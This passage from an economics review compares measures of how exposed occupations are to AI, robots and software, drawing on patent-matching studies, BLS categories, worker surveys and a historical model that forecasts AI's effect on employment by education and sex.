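The official US classification shows the same mixture. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published on 27 August, sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to the news site TechInformed, the Bureau combined three sources on what AI could do with two on observed use of Claude and Copilot, and put 206 occupations in the top category. These include web developers and personal financial advisers, but also customer service representatives. Firefighters, housekeeping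 cleaners and dental hygienists are in the lowest category, although hygienists are trained health workers.

The categories rank occupations against each other, so they would not show a rise in exposure that affected every job equally. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics factsheet from the same day, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, lists the areas where the bureau's staff expect most of the changes: computing, the arts and media, business, sales, office support and law.

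"Office work at many pay levels" describes the exposed jobs better than the usual "professional and technical". People in these jobs spend most of the day on text, figures, code or conversation, whether they are paid as lawyers or as call-centre staff. Teachers do not quite fit the phrase, but they are exposed too, since preparing lessons and explaining ideas are among the things people most often ask Claude to help with. As a label for exposed jobs, "technical" is more misleading than "professional", since it suits programmers but not electricians or dental hygienists.

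AI exposure partly follows the pattern of earlier computerisation, since clerical workers were exposed to both. The US Council of Economic Advisers found in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that its AI exposure measure correlates substantially with measures of past computerisation. In the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, exposure rises with the amount of routine cognitive work in an occupation and falls with the amount of routine manual work. AI seems to affect the office work that computers could already do, but not the factory work, and it also affects analysis and writing that computers could not do before.

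### Why use differs from exposure

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured adoption by asking workers directly. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so their national survey first asks people for their exact occupation. It then shows them the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for it, and asks which of these they regularly do and which they have used generative AI for. The adoption rate of a task is

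number who use AI for the task / number who do the task.

They asked these questions four times between August 2025 and May 2026. Adoption was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as analysing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services, and for manual tasks or direct work with people and equipment.

Exposure scores only partly predict AI adoption. Depending on the score, they account for 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations and 7% to 44% of the differences between tasks. Clerical and administrative workers use AI much less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues suggest this may be because these workers have modest technical skills or because compliance or data privacy rules stop them. Where use is higher than the scores predict, workers tend to have a lot of freedom over how they do their jobs.

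People who already use AI at work are therefore more likely to be professionals than people whose work AI could do. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Korea, where 51.8% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and the share rose with income and with an occupation's score on the ability-based measure. If clerks use AI less because of privacy rules and missing software, employers could remove those obstacles quite quickly, and the pattern of AI use across pay levels would then move closer to the pattern of exposure.

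AI can also go unused for a task because of a rule or a missing connection to other software, even when the model is good enough. Raters judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes to authorise drug refills and send the details to a pharmacy, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this. The general reasons Anthropic gives for use falling short of capability include legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to check the result.

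Even where AI is in use, many of the people doing the same work do without it. Within most occupations and tasks, Bick and colleagues found, fewer than half of workers use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the same survey, gives the figures:

| | At least 20% of workers use AI | At least 50% of workers use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occupations | More than 80% | 40% |
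| Share of tasks | More than 40% | Less than 3% |

An occupation can have a majority of AI users even when hardly any of its tasks do, because workers use AI for different tasks. For example, some accountants use it to draft letters and others use it to check figures. An exposure score for accountants can't capture this variation, and Bick and colleagues suggest that who adopts AI may matter as much as which tasks it can help with.

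Their survey also casts doubt on scores built from conversations. Bick and colleagues compared their task-level results with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no pair of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to the software that sorts conversations into tasks. It has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer who polishes a contract with ChatGPT is counted as an editor. The software put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing written documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

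This is a serious problem for Anthropic's score, and it probably affects the official US categories too, since two of their five sources are conversation data. Another difference is that the survey counts a worker who uses AI for a task occasionally the same as one who uses it all day, whereas conversation logs give heavy users more weight. The survey is better for identifying which occupations use AI because it starts from a known occupation. The logs are more useful for finding out how much people use AI and whether they hand the work over or do it jointly.

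## How do robots, software and AI compare on one yardstick?

Robots seem to have displaced manual workers, and computers displaced clerks, while AI mostly reaches people in offices. But these conclusions come from three different kinds of measurement. Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the robots that firms had installed. Autor, Levy and Murnane scored occupations for routine work and looked at where computers spread. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters which tasks a language model could speed up.

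These numbers have no common unit, so we can't tell whether an occupation with a β of 0.47 is more exposed to AI than a town with eight extra robots per thousand workers was to robots. The method can also affect who appears exposed. A count of robots includes only machines that somebody bought, whereas a rating of tasks includes anything a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If raters in 1980 had listed every task a robot might do, they would probably have included a lot of work that robots never ended up doing.

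A common method uses the same occupations, type of evidence and formula for each technology. Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) does this with patents, which exist for robots, software and AI and must describe what each invention does.

### Matching patents to tasks

Webb first sorted patents into robots, software and AI. He counted a program as software if a person had specified every action in advance, and as AI if it learned what to do from data. The AI group was fairly small, with 16,400 patents that yielded 8,000 verb-object pairs, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

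Those pairs come from patent titles. A program that parses grammar turns a title such as "method for diagnosing disease" into the pair "diagnose disease". It does the same to the task descriptions in O\*NET. For example, the doctors' task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". Patents and job descriptions rarely use the same nouns, so Webb grouped nouns into broader concepts, and "disease" can then match "condition".

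The next step is to measure how much of a technology's patenting goes into each pair. For pair c and technology t,

r_ct = (times c appears in the patents of t) / (times any pair appears in the patents of t).

An occupation's exposure is the average of these shares over all the pairs in its tasks. If task k has weight w_k, based on how important and frequent it is in the job, and contains n_k pairs, then

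exposure to t = Σ_k (w_k · sum of r_ct over the pairs in task k) / Σ_k (w_k · n_k).

Suppose "diagnose condition" makes up 0.3% of the pairs in AI patents and 0.01% of those in robot patents. An occupation has two equally important tasks with one pair each, "diagnose condition" and "reassure relative", and no patent mentions the second. Averaging the two tasks gives the occupation an exposure of 0.15% to AI and 0.005% to robots.

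Each technology's shares add up to 100%, however many patents it has. The scores therefore show which jobs a technology's inventors concentrated on, and Webb compares occupations by their rank. The scores can't show whether AI could do more work in total than robots could.

The pairs also omit context, so a mechanic diagnosing the condition of an engine and a doctor diagnosing the condition of a patient produce the same pair. A patent is weaker evidence than a sale because it shows only that someone hoped to build a machine.

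### Low, middle and high wages

In Webb's summary, low-wage jobs are most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. The table's last two columns compare an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th, between 1980 and 2010.

| Technology | Where exposure is highest | Some of the most exposed jobs | Employment share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
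| Robots | Lowest wages, falling steadily as pay rises | Forklift drivers, crane operators, janitors | −9% to −18% | −8% to −14% |
| Software | Middle wages | Broadcast equipment operators, sewage plant operators, parking attendants | −7% to −11% | −2% to −6% |
| AI | Near the 90th percentile of wages | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators | – | – |

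Robots do "muscle" work, in Webb's description, software processes information in routine ways, and AI detects patterns, makes judgements and optimises. This explains why some low-skilled workers are highly exposed to AI. Factory workers who inspect products for quality look for things that do not fit a pattern, and many AI patents cover that task. Exposure to AI dips slightly among the best-paid tenth of occupations.

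Patents can reflect what inventors want to automate, even if they haven't succeeded. Janitors rank highly in the robot column because inventors wanted to automate cleaning, though very few buildings had robot cleaners in 2010.

Webb's AI patents all predate today's language models, since he last revised the paper in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and almost three years before ChatGPT. The AI in these patents recognises images, predicts faults and classifies signals, but rarely generates text. College teachers are among the least exposed occupations in Webb's ranking, though they rank near the top of the language version of the score by Felten and colleagues.

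AI exposure rises with pay in both Webb's ranking and the ratings made for language models, but Webb's exposed professionals work with instruments, samples and physical processes, while those in the newer ratings work with text, figures and code. The general pattern is more credible because it has survived a large change in what AI can do. However, the patents behind Webb's ranking are badly out of date as a guide to which particular jobs AI affects in late 2026.

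### Do other patent studies find the same pattern?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma and Sousa (2023) compared the titles of about 8 million US patents with almost 18,000 O\*NET tasks. They measured similarity with a language model trained on patents rather than by matching pairs of words. The model turns each title and task into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity scores range from −1 to 1.

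Sytsma and Sousa counted a task and a patent as a match if they scored 0.80 or above. For photonics engineers, the task of designing new crystals matched a patent on nonlinear optical materials at 0.88. For betting-shop staff, the closest patent to the task of delivering tickets, cards and money to bingo callers was one on storing discount coupons with a camera phone. It scored 0.77, so the cut-off excluded this poor match.

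They did not score robots or software separately. Their comparison is between AI patents and all patents, and between different dates:

| | Around 1980 | By 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the occupations most exposed to all patents | Just below the median | The highest |
| Education of the group most exposed to all patents | Less than high school | College degree |
| Education of the group least exposed to all patents | College degree | Less education |
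| Most exposed occupation | Textile operators | Search marketing strategists |

By 2020 AI exposure also rose with wages, and occupations requiring a college degree were the most exposed to all eight types of AI that Sytsma and Sousa distinguish, from computer vision to speech recognition. This agrees with Webb, but Sytsma and Sousa find that other technology had also shifted toward higher-paid occupations. High-wage occupations were already becoming more exposed to patents in general by 2000, and the exposure of jobs requiring a college degree peaked around 2010, before the boom in machine learning. If that is right, AI continued an existing shift in what inventors were working on.

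There are two reasons to be careful with Sytsma and Sousa's scores. They describe every occupation by its tasks in August 2022, so a textile operator in 1980 is assigned the duties of one four decades later. They also add up the matches over an occupation's tasks without dividing by the number of tasks, so an occupation with a long official task list scores higher than one with a short list, other things being equal. This may partly explain why search marketing strategists rank first.

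The study closest to Webb's is British. Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, scored robots and AI separately. They used patents from 1980 to 2020 and the task descriptions in the UK's own occupational classification, and kept the closest 15% of matches between a patent and an occupation. They then compared workers by education:

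| Education | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | Highest of the three groups | Lowest of the three groups |
| High school | Similar to AI | Slightly above robots |
| College graduates | Lowest | Highest |

The result matches Webb's for American workers, although it comes from a different method and a different description of jobs. AI exposure also rises steadily with wages in the British data. Men are more exposed than women to both technologies at every level of education.

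The two studies disagree about robots. Webb finds that exposure to robots falls steadily as wages rise, whereas Lábaj and colleagues find that it peaks in the middle of the pay scale. They suggest that robots may not pay for themselves in the less predictable surroundings where many low-paid people work. The difference may also come from how they define a robot, because their search terms for robot patents include "control systems", "sensor" and apparently "computer" and "vision". Patents chosen this way will include a good deal of ordinary computing, which Webb would have classed as software. He also finds that exposure to software is highest in the middle of the pay scale.

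The British scores also show the limits of relying on patents up to 2020. Teaching, administrative and secretarial occupations have some of the lowest exposure to both technologies, which Lábaj and colleagues attribute to the personal contact and empathy that such work requires. That explanation is reasonable for care work, but language models now do much of the desk work of secretaries and teachers, and ratings of exposure to those models place office and administrative jobs among the most exposed.

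The studies agree that AI patents fall more heavily on educated and well-paid workers and that robot patents fall on people with little schooling. Their results for the lower half of the pay scale differ depending on which inventions count as robots.

### Does the past pattern of losses apply to AI?

Webb scored older technologies to learn what happens to exposed occupations. The employment and wage losses in his table are comparisons within industries, and the ranges reflect different sets of control variables. For example, he compares a factory's forklift drivers with other workers in the same industry, so the general decline of manufacturing does not by itself explain the losses.

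The losses in occupations exposed to robots look too large for robots alone to have caused them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots eliminated roughly 400,000 American jobs between 1990 and 2007. If only a quarter of the about 100 million Americans working in 1980 were in occupations that lost 9% of their employment, the loss would be more than 2 million jobs. The periods differ and a falling share is not quite the same as a lost job, but the gap is wide. Webb's robot score probably also reflects the effects of forklifts, conveyors, imports and whatever else reduced demand for manual work.

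Webb used these results to project AI's effect on wages. The ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of wages would fall by 4% if AI lowers the wages of exposed occupations as much as software did, and by 9% if it lowers them as much as robots did. In the United States, earnings at the 90th percentile were about 5.0 times those at the 10th in 1960 and 6.5 times in 2000. AI would reduce the 2000 ratio to 6.2 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, undoing between a sixth and two-fifths of the increase since 1960. The top 1% would be unaffected, because the very best-paid occupations are less exposed.

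Webb's forecast depends on his stated assumption that AI will substitute for exposed workers in the long run, as robots and software did. Inequality falls in his forecast because high earners lose. Althoff and Reichardt forecast a much larger fall, but in their model inequality falls because AI makes skilled work easier for everybody else, and average wages rise. A narrower gap between high and low earners could therefore come with very different changes in living standards.

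Webb's assumption may be hard to defend for the workers it matters most for. Sytsma and Sousa related employment growth in 261 occupations between 1990 and 2019 to patent exposure and to how routine each occupation was. For patents on processing human language, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure on employment growth is roughly

20 − 18 × (routine intensity) percentage points,

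where routine intensity is in standard deviations from the average. At average routine intensity, more exposure goes with 20 points more growth. Two standard deviations above the average, it goes with 16 points less. The sign changes at about 1.1. One standard deviation is roughly the step from an industrial machine repairer's job to a cashier's, so the estimate turns negative only for occupations that are clearly more routine than most.

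Only three of the eight types of AI had a clearly positive relationship with employment. Machine learning, the type closest to current systems, had no clear relationship with it, and neither did AI patents as a whole. Sytsma and Sousa also measure exposure at the end of the period, so some of the patents came after the employment growth they are supposed to explain, and inventors may have preferred to work on occupations that were growing. They describe the results as correlations. Still, the results give no evidence that exposure to AI patents had reduced employment by 2019 in jobs like chemical engineering and optometry, which involve much less routine work than telephone operation.

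European evidence from about the same time is mixed. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 countries from 2011 to 2019 and finds that employment shares rose on average in occupations more exposed to AI. In the British study, which covers 2012 to 2022, ten per cent more exposure to robot patents was associated with 0.27 percentage points less growth over five years in an occupation's total pay within its industry. The figure for AI patents was 0.43 points. Both estimates are only weakly significant.

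Lábaj and colleagues also tested Webb's central forecast, that AI shifts demand away from graduates. On its own, neither robot exposure nor AI exposure had a clear relationship with the pay going to graduates relative to high-school workers. When both were in the same regression, more exposure to robots was associated with a shift towards graduates, and more exposure to AI with a shift away from them. Webb would expect both directions, but the regression has only 152 observations and both results are only just significant at the 10% level. The AI estimate was zero without robots in the regression, which suggests that the two exposure scores are closely correlated and hard to tell apart in so small a sample.

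### Working conditions

Employment and pay leave out much of what a technology does to a job. Parteka, Wolszczak-Derlacz and Nikulin (2024), in *How digital technology affects working conditions in globally fragmented production chains*, compared more than 9 million workers in 22 European countries in about 2015, using Webb's scores for software, robots and AI. They measured a worker's conditions as

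hourly wage × (job quality in the occupation / average job quality in the country),

separately for six aspects of job quality, such as work intensity and career prospects. Someone who earns $20 an hour in an occupation whose social environment is 10% better than average would have a score of 22.

Workers in occupations highly exposed to software or robots had worse conditions than otherwise similar workers, but those in occupations highly exposed to AI did not. This fits Webb's view of AI as a different kind of technology, but it can't independently confirm that AI affects different jobs, because it uses his exposure scores. The measure of conditions also includes wages, which are high in AI-exposed jobs.

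The non-pay aspects of job quality are therefore more informative. Exposure to software and robots is associated with poorer prospects and less use of skill and discretion, while exposure to AI is associated with the opposite. But AI-exposed jobs are also more intense and have poorer physical environments. Parteka and colleagues compare different workers at one date, so these associations don't show that any technology improved or damaged anyone's job.

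The poorer physical environment is surprising for a technology that people associate with offices. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), which cites the European comparison, finds nearly the opposite in 754 American occupations. It combines 21 O\*NET ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion. Occupations more exposed to AI had fewer of these conditions, whether exposure was measured by the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues or the ability-based score of Felten and colleagues.

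The choice of AI score probably accounts for much of the difference. Webb's patent-based score is high for jobs in power plants, laboratories and factory inspection, which can be noisy or hazardous, while the newer scores are high for desk jobs. The countries and the measures of working conditions also differ. When Yu controlled for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the link became smaller on both scores and was no longer distinguishable from zero on the language-model ratings. Much of the link therefore arises because language models do office work.

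Yu also identified 286 occupations, with about 41 million jobs, that have worse conditions and less exposure on both AI scores than the median. They include construction labourers, lorry drivers, nursing assistants and restaurant cooks. Neither score covers robots, which Webb used patents to link to low-paid manual work.

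## How does AI compare with a century of earlier technology?

Webb compared robots, software and AI only from 1980, and he described every occupation by its recent tasks. A clerk in 1910 did little of what O\*NET now lists for clerks, so a longer comparison has to use what each job involved at the time. Liu and colleagues compiled a record of these earlier tasks for the United States from 1850 and matched nearly two centuries of patents to it.

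The paper's forecast that AI will move demand towards less educated occupations depends on this history. The journal also published comments by the economists William Kerr and Christina Patterson and a summary of the conference discussion. Several of the objections raised there affect how well the history supports the forecast.

### Matching old jobs to old patents

The DOT was first published in 1939, and no comparable source describes the tasks of most jobs before then. Liu and colleagues therefore asked a web-searching version of GPT-4o to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. It returned about 14 tasks for each occupation in each decade, or 84,393 in all. For example, it listed running the hoists that fed ore and coke into the furnace for blast furnace workers in 1910, and diagnosing hydraulic failures for airplane mechanics in 1950.

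A smaller language model then summarised about 12 million US patents. As Sytsma and Sousa had done, the researchers measured how close each patent was in meaning to each task. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the pair was among the closest 5% for that period. The exposure of task j is

exposure_j = (patents in the period that are close to task j) / (all patents in the period).

For an occupation with n tasks,

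mean exposure = (1/n) · Σ_j exposure_j

exposure concentration = (1/n) · Σ_j (exposure_j − mean exposure)².

The earlier example had two occupations, each with ten tasks and a mean exposure of 10%. Concentration is zero in the occupation where AI can do a tenth of every task, and 0.09 in the one where it can do all of one task and none of the others.

Because the researchers reset the cut-off for each decade, average exposure hardly rises in decades with more invention. The scores show which occupations were most exposed to new technology in each period but not how much of it there was, so they can't show whether AI is a bigger or smaller shock than electricity.

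Many of the matches are sensible. A patent on a machine for blowing window glass has glassworks operatives among its closest occupations, and Jerome's 1934 survey reports that the wages of blowers and gatherers fell by 40%. A refrigerator patent matches ice dealers. But a patent on a spindle for picking cotton matches textile weavers, who did not pick cotton. Liu and colleagues also point out that a technology can help the workers exposed to it. One of their examples is a calculating machine that matches accountants' task of preparing financial statements.

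Kerr worried that language models would project today's knowledge onto the past and make the method circular. The sources GPT-4o gave for its lists show some sign of this. For firemen in 1940, it cited the city of Dayton's annual report for that year, but also a current job-advertising site and Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues checked the lists against the DOT of 1939 and 1977 and against O\*NET for 2010. The lists were much closer to the official description of the same occupation than to that of a random one. The 2010 lists were so close to O\*NET that GPT-4o had probably been trained on it, so that part of the check is weak evidence of how well the model describes jobs that nobody had documented.

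The economist Katharine Abraham suggested telling the model to ignore both sources to see whether its lists changed. Dimitris Papanikolaou, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the model does not always follow such instructions and that nobody can be certain which sources it uses. The researchers also repeated the analysis with task lists from two other models, and the results were similar after 1910 and weaker before. This makes the choice of model less of a concern, though all three sets of lists could reflect the same hindsight.

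### What happened to exposed occupations

To relate exposure to jobs, Liu and colleagues estimated

ln(N_{T+10} / N_T) = β · mean exposure + γ · exposure concentration + controls,

where N_T is an occupation's employment in census year T. The controls always include a separate effect for each decade, so the equation compares occupations within the same decade. An occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation higher grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over ten years. One standard deviation more concentration went with 6 to 7 points more growth. Employment growth varies enormously between occupations, with a standard deviation of about 75 points a decade, and the whole equation explains only 2% to 5% of that variation. Technology of the kind that patents record was one influence among many.

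The estimates shrink under stricter comparisons. Among occupations in the same industry and decade, the estimated effect of mean exposure is about −8 points and that of concentration is +5. When the researchers control for how much of each occupation's work is manual or cognitive, the estimates are about −7 and +4, and the effect of concentration is only weakly significant.

Inventors may aim at occupations where labour is getting scarce, which would distort these figures. Liu and colleagues deal with this by predicting each field's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For instance, breakthroughs in railways led to later patents on other vehicles around 1900, and breakthroughs in information storage led to patents on computing in the 1980s and 1990s. For each task they calculate

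Z_j = Σ_c a_jc · (predicted patents in field c / all patents),

where a_jc is the share of field c's patents in the previous decade that were close to task j. They use Z_j in place of actual exposure to build the two measures, and the results barely change.

This works only if the earlier breakthroughs affected the exposed occupations through the later patents alone. Railways are an awkward example because they also opened distant markets to manufacturers, which directly changed the demand for factory workers.

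Patterson's main objection concerned concentration. The researchers give every task on a list the same weight, and the lists nearly always have ten to fifteen entries, whether the job is dentist or toll collector. Patterson had a language model list the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator, and it produced twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these are parts of a single task, connecting calls, which made up roughly 80% of the job by the model's estimate.

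Suppose mechanical switching took over eight of the operator's twelve entries completely and left the rest alone. With equal weights, mean exposure is 0.67 and concentration is 0.22. With the core task at 80% of the job, mean exposure rises to 0.80 and concentration falls to 0.16, so equal weights make the job look safer than it was.

Patterson concluded that concentrated exposure might go with job growth for either of two reasons. Workers may have moved to their other tasks, as the theory predicts, or concentrated exposure may tend to hit minor tasks and leave the core of the job intact. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because if the theory is right, a lawyer can lose a core task and still do well by spending more time on the others.

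Lawrence Schmidt, another of the researchers, answered that an important task is probably listed in several pieces and so gets more weight anyway. Papanikolaou added that their earlier work using O\*NET's importance weights had given similar results. These replies mostly defend mean exposure. The O\*NET weights also describe recent jobs, and nobody has equivalent weights for 1920. The replies therefore don't rule out Patterson's alternative explanation for the effect of concentration.

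### Slow diffusion and the weak decades

John Haltiwanger, an economist who studies firms, objected that patents are a poor guide to when a technology reaches workers. The barcode, patented in 1952, took decades to change shops. Papanikolaou agreed but said the alternatives, such as company filings and earnings calls, are also imprecise. Schmidt noted that many advances in AI cannot be patented at all.

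Liu and colleagues find that the employment loss following a decade's patents keeps growing for about fifty years before it levels off, so the ten-year figures probably understate the total. Abraham inferred that workers would have less time to adjust to AI if firms adopted it faster than they adopted electric motors.

Between 1880 and 1920 the estimates are close to zero, although steel, electricity and large factories spread in this period. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons. New machines may have complemented labour, particularly skilled office workers, more than later machines did. Railways widened markets and so raised demand for manufactured goods. The division of labour and mass immigration changed who could do factory work. The census also often gave factory jobs different titles from the artisan jobs they replaced.

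Changes in job titles could hide a large effect. When shoemaking moved from the artisan's shop to the factory, shoemakers and shoe-factory operatives were both exposed to shoemaking machinery. The number of shoemakers fell and the number of operatives rose, so a regression that averages over the two occupations shows little effect. Atack and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same operation done by hand and by machine.

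Liu and colleagues restrict the rest of their analysis to the years after 1910, when the census adopted more consistent titles and began to record industries. This is sensible, but the historical pattern that AI is supposed to reverse therefore leaves out most of the deskilling of craft work, which happened earlier. If the comparison included nineteenth-century factories, a technology that threatens trained workers might look less unusual.

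### A century that favoured educated occupations

For the years since 1910, Liu and colleagues add a measure of how fast patenting grew in each industry. When an industry's patents grew one standard deviation faster, employment across its occupations grew 8 to 10 points more over ten years. For each decade, they multiply each occupation's exposure, concentration and industry patenting by the estimated effects, and treat the result as the employment growth that technology accounts for.

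The table shows yearly gaps in the growth of employment shares, in percentage points. "Middle" here means production, transport and construction jobs.

| | 1910–2020 | 1910–1960 | 1950–1990 | 1980–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth over least educated fifth: actual | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Due to technology | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| High-skill over middle: actual | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
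| Due to technology | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Low-skill services over middle: actual | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Due to technology | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Technology accounts for about a third of the gap between the most and least educated occupations over the century. Its contribution stayed at about one point a year while the actual gap halved. The gap was widest before 1960, when technology explains the smallest share of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that government spending on education had raised the supply of educated workers.

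Job polarisation also appears in every period, including 1910–1960, though it was strongest after 1980. That supports the view that computers intensified an older pattern.

These figures are an accounting exercise on the same data that produced the estimates, so they don't test the method on new data. They also don't show that technology helped educated workers do their jobs. In this calculation, exposure has the same effect on every kind of occupation in a given decade, and technology favoured educated occupations largely by affecting other occupations. Educated occupations come out ahead if they are less exposed, if their exposure is more concentrated, or if they are in industries that patent more.

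Patterson also doubted the industry measure. Telephone companies patented automatic exchanges, which replaced operators, but also better cables and long-distance equipment, which increased demand for calls. The measure combines these patents and credits every telephone occupation, including operators, with the resulting growth. Patterson expected that removing this averaging would make technology's role in polarisation look larger. Papanikolaou accepted that the current framework cannot separate such effects, and said the team was working on a model that could.

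### When technology turned on cognitive work

A single average for the century also hides a change in the kind of work that technology affected. Liu and colleagues had the language model sort tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal, and split each occupation's exposure accordingly:

mean exposure = Σ_τ (share of tasks of type τ) · (mean exposure of those tasks).

NBER's research summary *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* reports that manual tasks made up 88% of exposure to technology in 1850 and about 60% in 2010, while the share from cognitive tasks rose from about 8% to 36%. Patents on software, networks and security were the largest source of exposure after 1980.

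The effect on employment changed too. The table gives the estimated effect of each type of exposure on employment growth.

| Type of task exposed | 1910–1970, over ten years | 1910–1970, over twenty years | 1960–2020, over ten years | 1960–2020, over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.8 | −4.3 | −2.6 | −5.1 |
| Cognitive | +5.3 | +7.3 | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Interpersonal | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

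The later losses in cognitive work are less certain than the earlier gains. The twenty-year estimate is only weakly significant, and it loses significance with a control for concentration. It is safer to say that technology stopped raising demand for exposed cognitive work than that it lowered demand by a known amount.

In the model, equipment and people became closer substitutes in cognitive tasks. Liu and colleagues think the later losses probably fell on routine cognitive tasks.

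Liu and colleagues call AI a reversal of the past. It would be one for the outcome by education, since technology favoured educated occupations in every period they measure. But the effects of technology had been shifting towards cognitive tasks for decades, and its direction in those tasks had already changed by the end of the 1960s. In both respects, AI looks more like a continuation of the software era. Technology's yearly contribution to the growth of educated occupations had also slipped, from 1.2 points in 1950–1990 to 0.9 in 1980–2020, which Liu and colleagues attribute to computers taking over cognitive work.

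### Simulating AI

The forecast for AI comes from a model, not from data on what AI has done. Liu and colleagues assume that AI can fully do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. For tasks that take one to five years, they halve the effect. They treat tasks that take longer, about 5% of the total, as out of reach. Altogether, about a third of tasks are exposed. They also assume that "AI capital", the systems that do these tasks, gets 14% cheaper each year for ten years, as computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015.

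Most of the result depends on how easily firms swap people for AI within a task. Let ν be that elasticity of substitution, χ the elasticity of substitution between occupations, ζ the response of labour supply to pay, and s the share of capital in costs. When AI capital becomes 1% cheaper for all of an occupation's tasks, the occupation's pay changes relative to others by approximately

−s(ν − χ) / (ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)) per cent.

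Pay falls if ν is greater than χ. With the paper's values (s = 0.4, ν = 4.63, χ = 1.34, ζ = 0.42), pay falls by 0.43% and employment falls by 0.42 times as much, or 0.18%.

The price falls by 78% over ten years, which is too much for this approximation, so the model has to be solved in full. Leaving aside changes in the rest of the economy, an occupation in which AI can do every task loses roughly 30% of its employment. An occupation in which AI can do a third of the tasks loses only about 4%, because workers move their time to the other two-thirds. The forecast therefore depends on whether workers really can move their time this way, which is the question Patterson raised.

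The next table shows the forecasts as differences in employment growth per year. One column uses the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues instead of the rule about training time.

| Comparison | Main assumptions | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth against least educated fifth | −0.65% | −1.21% |
| Managers against middle-skill jobs | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales and professional jobs against middle-skill jobs | −0.29% | −0.82% |
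| Clerical and technical jobs against middle-skill jobs | −0.85% | −1.12% |
| Most female fifth against most male fifth | −0.53% | −0.56% |

Under the main assumptions, clerks and technicians lose more than managers and professionals, and occupations with average education shrink most. This again resembles the software era. Professionals fare much worse under the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, possibly because those ratings don't treat tasks as protected when they take years to learn. The education gap is therefore sensitive to one of the main assumptions, that long training protects a task.

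Small differences in employment can also come with large differences in pay. In the model, workers do not move readily between occupations, so a gap of 0.65% a year in employment implies a gap of roughly 1.5% a year in pay.

The forecast covers only AI, but other technology will presumably continue to have an effect. If that technology kept favouring educated occupations by 0.9 points a year, as it did from 1980 to 2020, AI's effect of 0.65 points a year in the other direction would offset most, but not all, of the gain. With the other ratings, educated occupations would lose about 0.3 points a year overall. This estimate is crude because some of the 0.9 points came from software whose work AI may take over, but it shows why "partial" reversal is the right description.

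The value of ν deserves more doubt than it gets, because Liu and colleagues derive it from the average effect of exposure since 1910, and most of that exposure was to manual tasks. They then apply it to cognitive tasks, where they estimate that technology raised employment until about 1970 and reduced it only modestly afterwards. AI may well replace people in cognitive tasks as readily as machines did in manual ones, but the history of cognitive work does not support that assumption.

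Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI might instead work more like extra education, making the worker more productive, but they call this "perhaps highly speculative". It would be less speculative if they meant AI that helps with part of a task, since technology seems to have affected cognitive work that way for much of the century.

### Robots, women's work and what the model omits

Kerr largely accepted the forecast for AI that only does cognitive work, noting that it matches Webb's finding that AI exposure peaks among well-paid occupations. But companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and Kerr wrote that for this combination "all bets are off". A self-driving lorry, for example, uses AI to do one of the jobs that gain in the simulation. The model does not include robots, and the published replies do not address Kerr's point.

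Kerr also doubted that anyone can predict a technology's effects from a list of tasks. Someone looking at early smartphones might have guessed that they would handle payments and navigation, but probably not that their largest effect on work would be ride-hailing.

Michèle Tertilt was surprised that AI would reduce demand for women's work, since teachers, nurses and childcare workers seem hard to automate. She suggested that the model might overstate the importance of paperwork, which takes up few of these workers' hours, because it does not weight tasks. Papanikolaou replied that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs.

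Equitable Growth's *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a 2025 working paper from a Washington research centre, finds that women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men. This evidence from outside the model supports the reply on exposure, but Tertilt could still be right about nurses. The average effect on women depends on how losses among clerks compare with gains elsewhere, which the simulation would estimate better if it weighted tasks by time.

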